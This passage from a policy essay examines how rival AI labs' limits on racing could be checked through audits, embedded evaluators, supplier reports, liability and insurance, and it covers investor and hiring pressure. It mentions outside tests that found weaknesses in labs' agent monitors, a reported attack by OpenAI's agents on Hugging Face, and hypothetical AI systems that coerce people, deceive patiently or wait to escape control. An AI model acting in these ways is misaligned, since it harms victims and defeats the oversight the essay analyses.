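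Companies also measure things differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question Anthropic put to employees in its productivity survey and how long they spent answering. An agreement would have to define each measure before companies could compare figures.

### Whistleblower channels

Employees can see much of what a published report leaves out. For example, reporters learned about the one-week test of GPT-4o from people who knew about it firsthand. But employees may not notice a breach, or may be afraid to report it, so their silence is weak evidence that a company is complying. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know what a company is doing.

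California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover an engineer who noticed an undeclared training run. It also might not cover reports that a company broke a voluntary agreement, since doing so may be neither illegal nor immediately dangerous. Companies could address this by agreeing in advance that any employee may report a breach to a named outside body. If that body kept the details confidential, employees could report breaches without giving trade secrets to competitors.

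### Reports from chip and cloud suppliers

Chipmakers know how many chips they have sold to each customer, and cloud companies know how many each one rents. Their records are useful because they don't depend on the developer's honesty. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about very large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

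Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. If the supplier reported every three months, it might reveal the run only after it had ended. Daily reports would show within days that the developer had enough chips for such a run.

The number of chips a company has doesn't show whether it is using them to train a new model, answer customers' questions or test safeguards. Google also designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers, so it would be reporting on itself. But suppliers' records could reveal something about a foreign developer that refuses to admit inspectors, if it depends on American chips or data centers.

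Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other AI developers while building their own models. To protect the developers' secrets, suppliers could report to a government agency that would tell the other companies only whether anyone had exceeded the limit.

### Audits

An auditor can vouch for a company's confidential information without revealing it. The auditor visits for a set period, reads internal documents and questions the staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts of its report with and without redactions. METR asked for more evidence and, after comparing the versions, judged that the redactions were justified on balance.

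Auditors can also test safeguards instead of relying on a description of them. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which outside researchers tested the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They found previously unknown weaknesses in both.

A serious audit sometimes finds fault with a company's claims. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case on the risks of automated research. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

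Audits miss what happens between visits and whatever the company declines to show. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. According to the report, each company could also leave the pilot without anyone announcing it. In an agreement to limit racing, an unannounced exit would defeat the purpose, because the other companies would need to know at once that one of them had stopped admitting the auditors.

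### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so they can notice changes that an auditor would miss between visits. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting a team of these evaluators to help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff had started to receive this access. Six METR staff have company computers and workspace and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

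Anthropic can't block METR from publishing its risk analysis, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive information, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. A rival would therefore learn METR's conclusions but not necessarily the evidence for them.

Donations pay for most of METR's work, and METR has not accepted money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In the six months to August 2026 it raised about $71 million in commitments, so unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat before the experiment there, it doesn't have to please a client to pay its staff. But AI companies give it large amounts of free use of their models.

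Evaluators who work at several companies collect secrets from all of them, which makes the evaluators a target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models through METR's account, and in May others tried to access its internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

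### The precedent of bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency station examiners at the largest banks. Examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank can't remove them for being too strict. Their findings mostly stay confidential, which protects the bank's secrets but makes it hard for the public to judge the examiners.

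Examiners who spend years inside a bank can start to adopt its point of view. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. Beim found that the New York Fed's staff deferred too much to banks and were reluctant to speak up. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, who later released secret recordings of colleagues hesitating to challenge the bank. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her for her findings.

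Having many examiners doesn't solve the problem either. In 2012, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, and they missed the danger of a set of trades that lost the bank more than $6 billion.

Bank regulators try to keep examiners independent by moving them between banks every few years. Federal law also bars some senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they have supervised until a year after they leave the government. AI evaluators could adopt both rules, but replacements would be harder to find because few people have the necessary skills.

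Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees.

METR has criticized Anthropic's reports, which suggests that friendship has not kept it from speaking out so far. The objection about access is harder to answer, because an evaluator that a company can remove has much less power than a bank examiner. Congress could change this by requiring companies to have embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposed in November, and by letting only a regulator remove them.

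### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far of what deep access can reveal. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any increase was due to AI. The work ran from August 12 to October 29, so it began before Amodei's commitment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment and held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

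Anthropic gave METR measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the amount of computing power used for each kind of training, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's full list, which also includes forecasts for a future model. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

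Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Several measurements contributed to this judgment:

| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How much faster did Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks rise after October 2025? | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
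| How much does that depend on the method of analysis? | Other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| What if the analysis includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. An outsider who saw only the public models could not have done that, and might not have noticed the acceleration at all, because much of the evidence for it came from the newest internal models. Access also helped METR interpret the staff's impressions. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is very different from the company as a whole progressing 12 times faster.

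In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is reasonable in a race, since publishing a faster way to train models would help everyone speed up. METR was still allowed to tell readers where the redactions had affected its findings.

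Redactions are less of a problem for checking an agreement between companies than they are for science. A rival needs to know whether Anthropic has kept to the limit, and METR could answer that without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. Giving rivals only that answer might be safer, because in some of the models of racing, companies take less care when they learn how close their competitors are. But a rival that gets only the answer has to trust METR completely. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let officials check METR's reasoning without making the report public.

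A more serious limit is that, partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Inspectors would need that information to enforce the cap on research that Lifland prefers. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. The bank examiners' problem can appear early too, since one member of METR's team had already received a job offer from Anthropic. The person declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

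### Finding a breach in time

Suppose a lead of 90 days would be decisive, and a company breaks a waiting period by secretly using a new model that doubles the speed of its research. Each day of cheating then gains it one extra day of progress. If evaluators check the records every week, and it takes three more weeks to confirm the breach and stop it, the company gains at most 28 days. If they check every six months, it could gain about 200 days.

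If the model instead made research five times as fast, each day of cheating would gain the company four days. Even with weekly checks, it could gain 112 days, more than enough to win. So evaluators will have to work faster as AI speeds up research.

METR's review appeared on November 5, about 16 weeks after the date when it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold. That would be too slow to police a 90-day lead, although METR was studying a year of progress, not trying to catch a breach. Its estimate would also be too imprecise to enforce a limit on the pace of research. If an agreement let companies improve their models at up to 1.5 times the old rate, METR's estimate of 1.3 to 3 times could mean that Anthropic was complying or that it was going twice as fast as allowed.

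Permanent evaluators could check a waiting period much more quickly, because they would only have to compare the date a model was finished with records of who had used it for research. Companies that want a limit they can trust should therefore prefer rules about dates and computing power to rules about the overall pace of progress.

Someone also has to act on what the evaluators find. METR can publish a warning, but it can't order Anthropic to stop a training run. In the earlier two-company example, catching one offender in four was enough to deter breaches if the fine exceeded 48, but this assumes the winner can be made to pay. A company with a decisive lead might be able to ignore the fine, so a regulator would need the power to halt the work as soon as evaluators confirmed a breach.

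## Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes an AI company pay if its AI harms someone, but leaves the company to decide how to avoid that harm. Speed limits, tests and inspections require somebody to decide in advance what the company must do.

Suppose a company can release a model now or spend another month on safety work. The month would cost it $100 million in sales but cut the chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage from 3% to 1%. If the company would have to pay for all the damage, the extra month saves it an expected $200 million, so it waits. If victims would win in court only 40% of the time, the expected saving falls to $80 million, and the company releases the model now.

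Liability applies to every company that American courts can reach, so it needs no agreement between competitors. It also covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A test before release would have come too late to prevent that attack, but a victim can sue whether or not the model was on sale.

Liability can also give a company a reason to take care when it expects its rival to be careless. In the version of the two-company race where one careless company creates the whole 8% risk of disaster, a company with a careless rival gains 20 by cutting care too, and loses nothing. Suppose courts made careless companies compensate the victims, with two careless companies splitting the damages equally and a careful company paying nothing. Cutting care would then bring an 8% chance of paying half the damages, which outweighs the gain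 of 20 if the damages exceed 500.

### Where negligence law falls short

Under negligence, the usual American rule for accidents, the victim must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The rule only works if courts can determine both.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) calls this an "impossible burden" for victims of AI, because the companies hold the evidence about design and training. "Impossible" goes too far, since courts can order a company to hand over documents. But experts may still disagree about whether a different training method would have prevented the harm. If a criminal planned an attack with help from three companies' models, each company could blame the other two or the criminal.

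It is also unsettled how far a developer is responsible for what its customers tell a model to do (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). AI agents that act on their own create a further gap, because the main American hacking law requires proof of intent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In Stanciuc's article, the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

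Negligence law is better suited to judging precautions than speed. A court can ask whether a company should have tested a model for longer, but will rarely ask whether it should have built the model so soon. Under negligence law, a company that has taken reasonable care isn't liable for the harm its model still causes. Racing could also lower the standard of reasonable care. If every developer tests its models for a week, each can argue that a week is normal. Courts can find a whole industry careless, but they treat its customs as evidence of what care is reasonable.

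Even a victim who wins in court may not be able to collect the damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that in mid-2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have paid a sudden $20 billion claim, Anthropic and OpenAI would have needed more money from their investors, and smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not have paid. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown since then, but the worst disasters could cost more than any company owns. If a company with $100 billion creates a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $1 billion. After a catastrophe that killed most people or brought down the government, there would be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case.

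### Weil's proposal

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He proposes making companies pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss).

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks or coerces people into taking part, some of whom fall ill. The victims' medical bills might be modest, but a more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover the bills but not the risk of that worse outcome.

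Suppose each release of a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost is $10 million per release. Suppose also that 1 release in 100 leads to a smaller accident and a successful claim. If the company must pay an extra $1 billion on each of those claims, it pays an average of $10 million extra per release, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe. It would then be willing to spend up to $10 million on a precaution that removed both risks.

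American law would have to change a good deal to allow this. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages. If the victims had lost $5 million, an extra $1 billion would be 200 times their loss. Legislatures could relax the recklessness requirement, but the limit on size comes from the Constitution, so courts might reduce the award even if a statute allowed it.

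Someone would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. If a jury put it at 1 in 10,000, the extra charge would be $10 billion, and at 1 in a million it would be $100 million. AI experts' estimates differ by more than this factor of 100. A company facing such a bill would have a strong reason to hide a near miss or settle quietly with the victims, so the scheme would work best alongside compulsory incident reports and outside evaluators.

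In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might eliminate near misses without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. For example, a company could train its model out of small, clumsy deceptions but leave it capable of a large, patient one. He would therefore base the extra damages largely on how much preventing the small accident would also have helped to prevent the catastrophe.

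Weil also concedes that the scheme would work poorly if companies expected near misses to be rare. If only 1 release in 10,000 led to a claim, each claim would have to cost $100 billion, which would bankrupt many companies. The scheme is therefore least useful against a catastrophe that comes without warning.

### How compulsory insurance would work

Weil's framework also includes compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurance can compensate victims up to the policy limit even if the company goes bankrupt. It also turns a possible future loss into a premium the company has to pay now.

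Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover. An insurer thinks that a careful company has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a loss that large, and a careless one 2%. Before overheads and profit, it would charge the careful company $50 million a year and the careless one $200 million. A careless company that became a careful one by improving its safeguards would save $150 million a year, whether or not it ever had an accident.

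The saving disappears if the insurer can't tell the two companies apart. It would then charge both the same, and each company would have less reason to take care than if it had no insurance, because the insurer would pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers reduce it by making customers pay the first part of any loss, inspecting them, and refusing claims if they broke the policy's conditions. The nuclear industry's insurer, for instance, considers inspection grades when it sets premiums. An AI insurer could insist on embedded evaluators, or refuse to cover any model they hadn't examined.

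Insurers don't always use these powers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) summarizes Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's study of insurance against cyberattacks, which found that insurers competed on price and coverage and required little security from their customers. Insurers may even have helped finance the criminals by routinely reimbursing ransom payments. If several insurers competed to cover a few AI companies, the most lenient might win the business.

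*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore recommends a single specialized insurer for catastrophes only, ideally a mutual company owned by the developers it covers. A monopoly could overcharge, so a regulator might have to review its premiums. The paper also recommends barring AI companies from meeting the requirement through pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent. Its author works for an AI insurance company, which might benefit from compulsory cover.

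### The Price-Anderson Act

The main American precedent is nuclear power. In the 1950s, private insurers would not fully cover commercial reactors at any price the utilities could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which backed the industry with a federal guarantee. It has renewed the Act repeatedly, most recently until 2065.

The Act now works mainly as a pool. Each nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. The total comes to roughly $16 billion. After a serious accident, operators give up many of their legal defenses, so victims generally don't have to prove negligence.

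In return, the Act caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage. The cap is a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers would bear $84 billion of the cost of a $100 billion accident. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the cap would save the operator an expected $840,000 per reactor per year.

An AI insurance pool would have mixed effects on racing. If five developers shared the cost of accidents equally, each would pay only a fifth of the damage it caused, so it would have less reason to take care. But each would also pay a fifth of the damage its rivals caused, which would give it a reason to insist on inspecting them. A cap on liability would also make haste less expensive, unless Congress set the cap very high or charged the companies for the risk above it.

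The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance like that required for nuclear plants. Allen replies that a nuclear accident happens at one known site with one regulator, whereas a single faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This is a good objection to requiring such insurance for every business that uses AI. It is weaker for catastrophes caused by the developers themselves, since there are only about five leading developers and a regulator could easily find them.

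### The insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Most insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Allen reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's unproven allegation could leave a customer without cover. Other insurers have been more hesitant. AIG filed for an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it.

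A few companies now sell policies written for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Testudo began covering lawsuits over generative AI in January 2026. But the amounts are small beside the possible losses, as these figures from Allen and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* show:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Largest policy from Armilla, a specialist AI insurer | $25 million |
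| Largest policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks | Up to $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement, paid from its own funds | $1.5 billion |
| Most that commercial insurers could cover for one company | About $20 billion |
| Spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers | About $1.1 trillion |

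If Congress required each AI company to carry $20 billion of insurance, a company would need almost 70 times as much as OpenAI reportedly has. A $1 trillion loss would use up nearly all the spare capital of U.S. property and casualty insurers. Only a government could insure a loss that large, and it would be giving the companies another subsidy unless it charged them a premium that matched the risk.

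Insurers have reason to be cautious about AI because they have little data on past losses, they can't see how their customers use it, and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. The attack on Hugging Face added another worry. If a cyber policy covers only the actions of a "user", an insurer that takes that to mean a person might not pay for damage done by an AI agent.

Allen also cites two insurance law scholars who are more optimistic, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey. They argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a separate market for AI insurance will grow. They may be right about everyday losses such as chatbot mistakes. But existing policies usually exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the catastrophes that matter most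 here.

AI companies have also used contracts to pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A business that pays $100,000 a year could recover no more than that for most kinds of harm, however large its losses. The terms don't bind people or companies that haven't agreed to them. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so the cap wouldn't apply if it sued.

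### The dispute over exemptions and fault

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" was to hold AI's creators liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, he accused AI companies of warning about extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield", which he refused to give them (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

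Amodei's published position is different. The antitrust waiver he had asked for that month would protect talks between competitors but wouldn't stop the victim of an accident from suing. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. His main disagreement with Bessent is that he thinks liability is not enough and wants regulation as well.

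If obeying the law were a complete defense in a lawsuit, a company would know how to avoid liability and might find insurance more easily, but it would have little reason to do more than the law required. Suppose a law requires 30 days of testing, and on day 29 an engineer finds a danger that the tests don't cover. With that defense, the company could release the model on day 31 without worrying about damages. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof.

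Amodei also wants responsibility to depend on fault. The main alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The proposals in Congress differ on this, and the Future of Life Institute has written a model bill of its own:

| Proposal | When a developer would be liable |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | For defective design, failure to warn or a broken express warranty, with some strict liability |
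| Trump America AI Act, draft of March 2026 | If it breaches a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, 2026 | If it fails to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities |
| CLAIM Act, draft of October 2026 | For harm, even if it took reasonable care |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill, 2026 | For catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, whether or not it was at fault |

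A bill from Senators Hawley and Durbin would treat AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that a business using the AI could ask a court to drop the business from the case if the developer was available and solvent. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a second bill. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Europe offers no ready model, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

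Strict liability discourages racing more than negligence does, because a company is liable for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. That gives it a reason to delay a model as well as to test it. Victims also don't have to prove what happened inside the company, though they still have to prove that its model caused the harm. The main objection is that a developer would pay for all the harm from its model but receive only part of the benefit. If a model saved the lives of thousands of patients, most of the benefit would go to them, so strict liability might make a company hold back a model that was worth releasing.

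Weil (2024) thinks this is a reason to help useful AI in other ways, and he considers liability the best foundation for AI policy. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* replied to three researchers who saw liability mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived. Liability has the advantage that officials don't need to know which precautions work. But it relies on the company to estimate its own risks correctly, and a company that sincerely believes its model is safe will release it however large the damages might be.

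### When a company expects to win everything or go bankrupt

The threat of damages does little to deter a company that could win an enormous prize. Suppose winning the race is worth $1 trillion, and taking less care raises a company's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, an expected gain of $100 billion. If taking less care also adds a 4% chance of a disaster that costs the public $10 trillion, the public's expected loss is $400 billion, four times the company's expected gain.

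If the company owns $400 billion, it can lose no more than that in court, so its expected damages are at most $16 billion. It therefore takes less care, and a larger award would make no difference because the company couldn't pay it. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second has even less reason to be careful, since it would lose its assets anyway. And if the winner of the race became powerful enough to ignore the courts, its expected damages would be even lower.

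*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* expresses doubt that Altman or Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident. Its author takes this to suggest that something besides the companies' limited assets is driving their choices.

An advantage of insurance is that the company must pay the premium before it knows whether it will win. But an insurer that covers only the first $20 billion of the damage would charge about $800 million for a 4% risk, and the company would readily pay that for a gain of $100 billion. Compulsory insurance could stop such a company only if insurers refused to cover it and the law forbade it to train or use frontier models without cover. Insurers would then decide who may develop AI, much as a licensing agency would, but they would lose only $20 billion in a $10 trillion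 disaster.

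## Pressure from investors and the competition for staff

Liability makes carelessness more expensive, and the other measures limit what companies can do with their models. None of these measures changes how a frontier developer raises money or recruits researchers. A company can pass every test and still want to hurry, because investors and job candidates prefer companies that seem to be winning. AI companies also pay researchers largely in shares, so a company that disappoints investors finds it harder to hire.

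### How one model pays for the next

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 shows in unusual detail how a successful model helps to pay for its successor.

A better model first brings in customers. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). First-half revenue was $16.3 billion, so revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Seasonal demand may also have contributed, and companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger.

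Growing revenue then raises the company's valuation. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and about $1.5 trillion in November, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Anthropic (2026) offered 956 million new shares at $83 each, to raise about $79 billion for roughly 5% of the company. If investors had valued it a third lower, the same shares would have raised about $53 billion.

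Most of the money goes on computing power for serving customers and training the next model. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which Rijo describes as spread over two decades. That averages $45 billion a year, about two-thirds of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic also spent $5 billion that quarter on short-term computing, which costs much more than computing ordered years ahead. This suggests that the company was in a hurry, though it may have needed the chips for existing customers.

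Its main competitors raise money on a similar scale:

| Company | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | $85 billion in its public offering | $1.8 trillion at an early peak |
| Anthropic | $81 billion in its public offering, including shares sold by existing holders | About $1.5 trillion |
| OpenAI | $15 billion privately by November 12 | $1.25 trillion |

Anthropic is not short of cash. It reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, according to an article in The Register quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Mowshowitz puts its cash before the offering at $131 billion. The offering would bring that to about $210 billion, which is enough to survive a long delay but less than a quarter of what the company has promised to spend. The rest has to come from customers or from investors who still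 believe in the company.

A delay could cost a company much more in lost position than in lost sales. At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic takes in about $184 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, holding it back for two weeks costs about $260 million in sales. If the delay also adds one percentage point to the chance that Anthropic falls behind and loses a quarter of its value, the added risk is an expected loss to shareholders of $3.75 billion, about 14 times as much. Shareholders should therefore mind a delay much less if it applies to every company.

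### Have investors changed a release date?

The known cases of rushed testing are weak evidence of investor pressure, because the press reports on GPT-4o and o3 did not describe shareholders demanding an earlier release. A company raising money probably wants something impressive to show, but that doesn't prove that any particular model came out sooner as a result.

Investors can also write deadlines into their deals. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, with the right to cut the amount to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change that October. This deadline concerned the company's structure and not its models.

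In September 2026 Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year, saying that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment" (Ma 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Later that month he said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu.

Safety was probably not OpenAI's only reason for delaying its offering. Ma notes that the *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning toward a delay, mainly because of SpaceX's offering, after which SpaceX's shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. That report came before the Hugging Face incident. Delaying an offering also doesn't delay a model. OpenAI avoids the quarterly scrutiny that comes with a listing, but it still needs to raise money.

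OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion privately at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, Basu reports. In early November it raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Five days later the total had reached $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Investors may have valued OpenAI lower because it had paused the training of its top models in September. But Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, describes several volatile weeks in which investors questioned technology valuations generally, which could explain the lower valuation just as well.

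Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on November 30, 11 days after its shares began trading. Its shares rose, but it had already sold the new shares by then. A company that still needed to raise money might not have taken the same risk.

### The contest for researchers

The competition for AI researchers became much more expensive in 2025, when Meta tried to catch up by hiring from its rivals. In June it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large, and that the money wasn't all a signing bonus. The *New York Times* reported that one 24-year-old researcher turned down about $125 million over four years but accepted after Meta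 doubled the offer.

Those cases were exceptional, but pay rose for other staff too. The *Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's average stock compensation in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee. Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 include a $2 billion charge for matching donations, a benefit it offers employees who give shares to charity.

Rising valuations make it easier to pay this much. A researcher who received $2 million in Anthropic shares at the May 2026 valuation would have held almost $3 million at the offering price. A company whose valuation was flat would have had to pay almost $1 million more to match that gain.

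Researchers also want computing power, because they can't test ideas about large models without it. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that recruits were asking him for the fewest people to manage and the most chips. Researchers with access to the best model can work on problems that don't yet arise elsewhere, and that experience helps them find their next job. A company loses a little of this appeal if it holds back its best model even from its own staff, as Anthropic now does for 14 days.

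Departing researchers take know-how with them. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and Meta's recruits in 2025 included people who had helped build OpenAI's first reasoning models. Researchers may not take code or documents when they leave, but they remember which experiments failed. If a rival plans to try ten methods for three weeks each, one after another, a recruit who knows seven of them don't work can save it 21 weeks.

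When staff move between companies, leads get shorter, which may make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows all capabilities and enmity is 1, a leader whose margin shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 faces an 80% chance of disaster instead of 70%. But people who change jobs also bring safety techniques that their old company might otherwise have kept to itself.

### The race to the top

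Amodei's answer to these pressures is the "race to the top", in which companies copy a rival's responsible practices after losing recruits to it. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He also claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In support of this claim, Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

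Researchers seem to care about more than money. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. When Meta made its large offers that summer, Amodei refused to match them individually, and said many of his staff had turned Meta down. But Anthropic's models and valuation were improving quickly, so we can't tell from these figures how much people were drawn by its reputation for care and how much they wanted to work at a company that was doing well.

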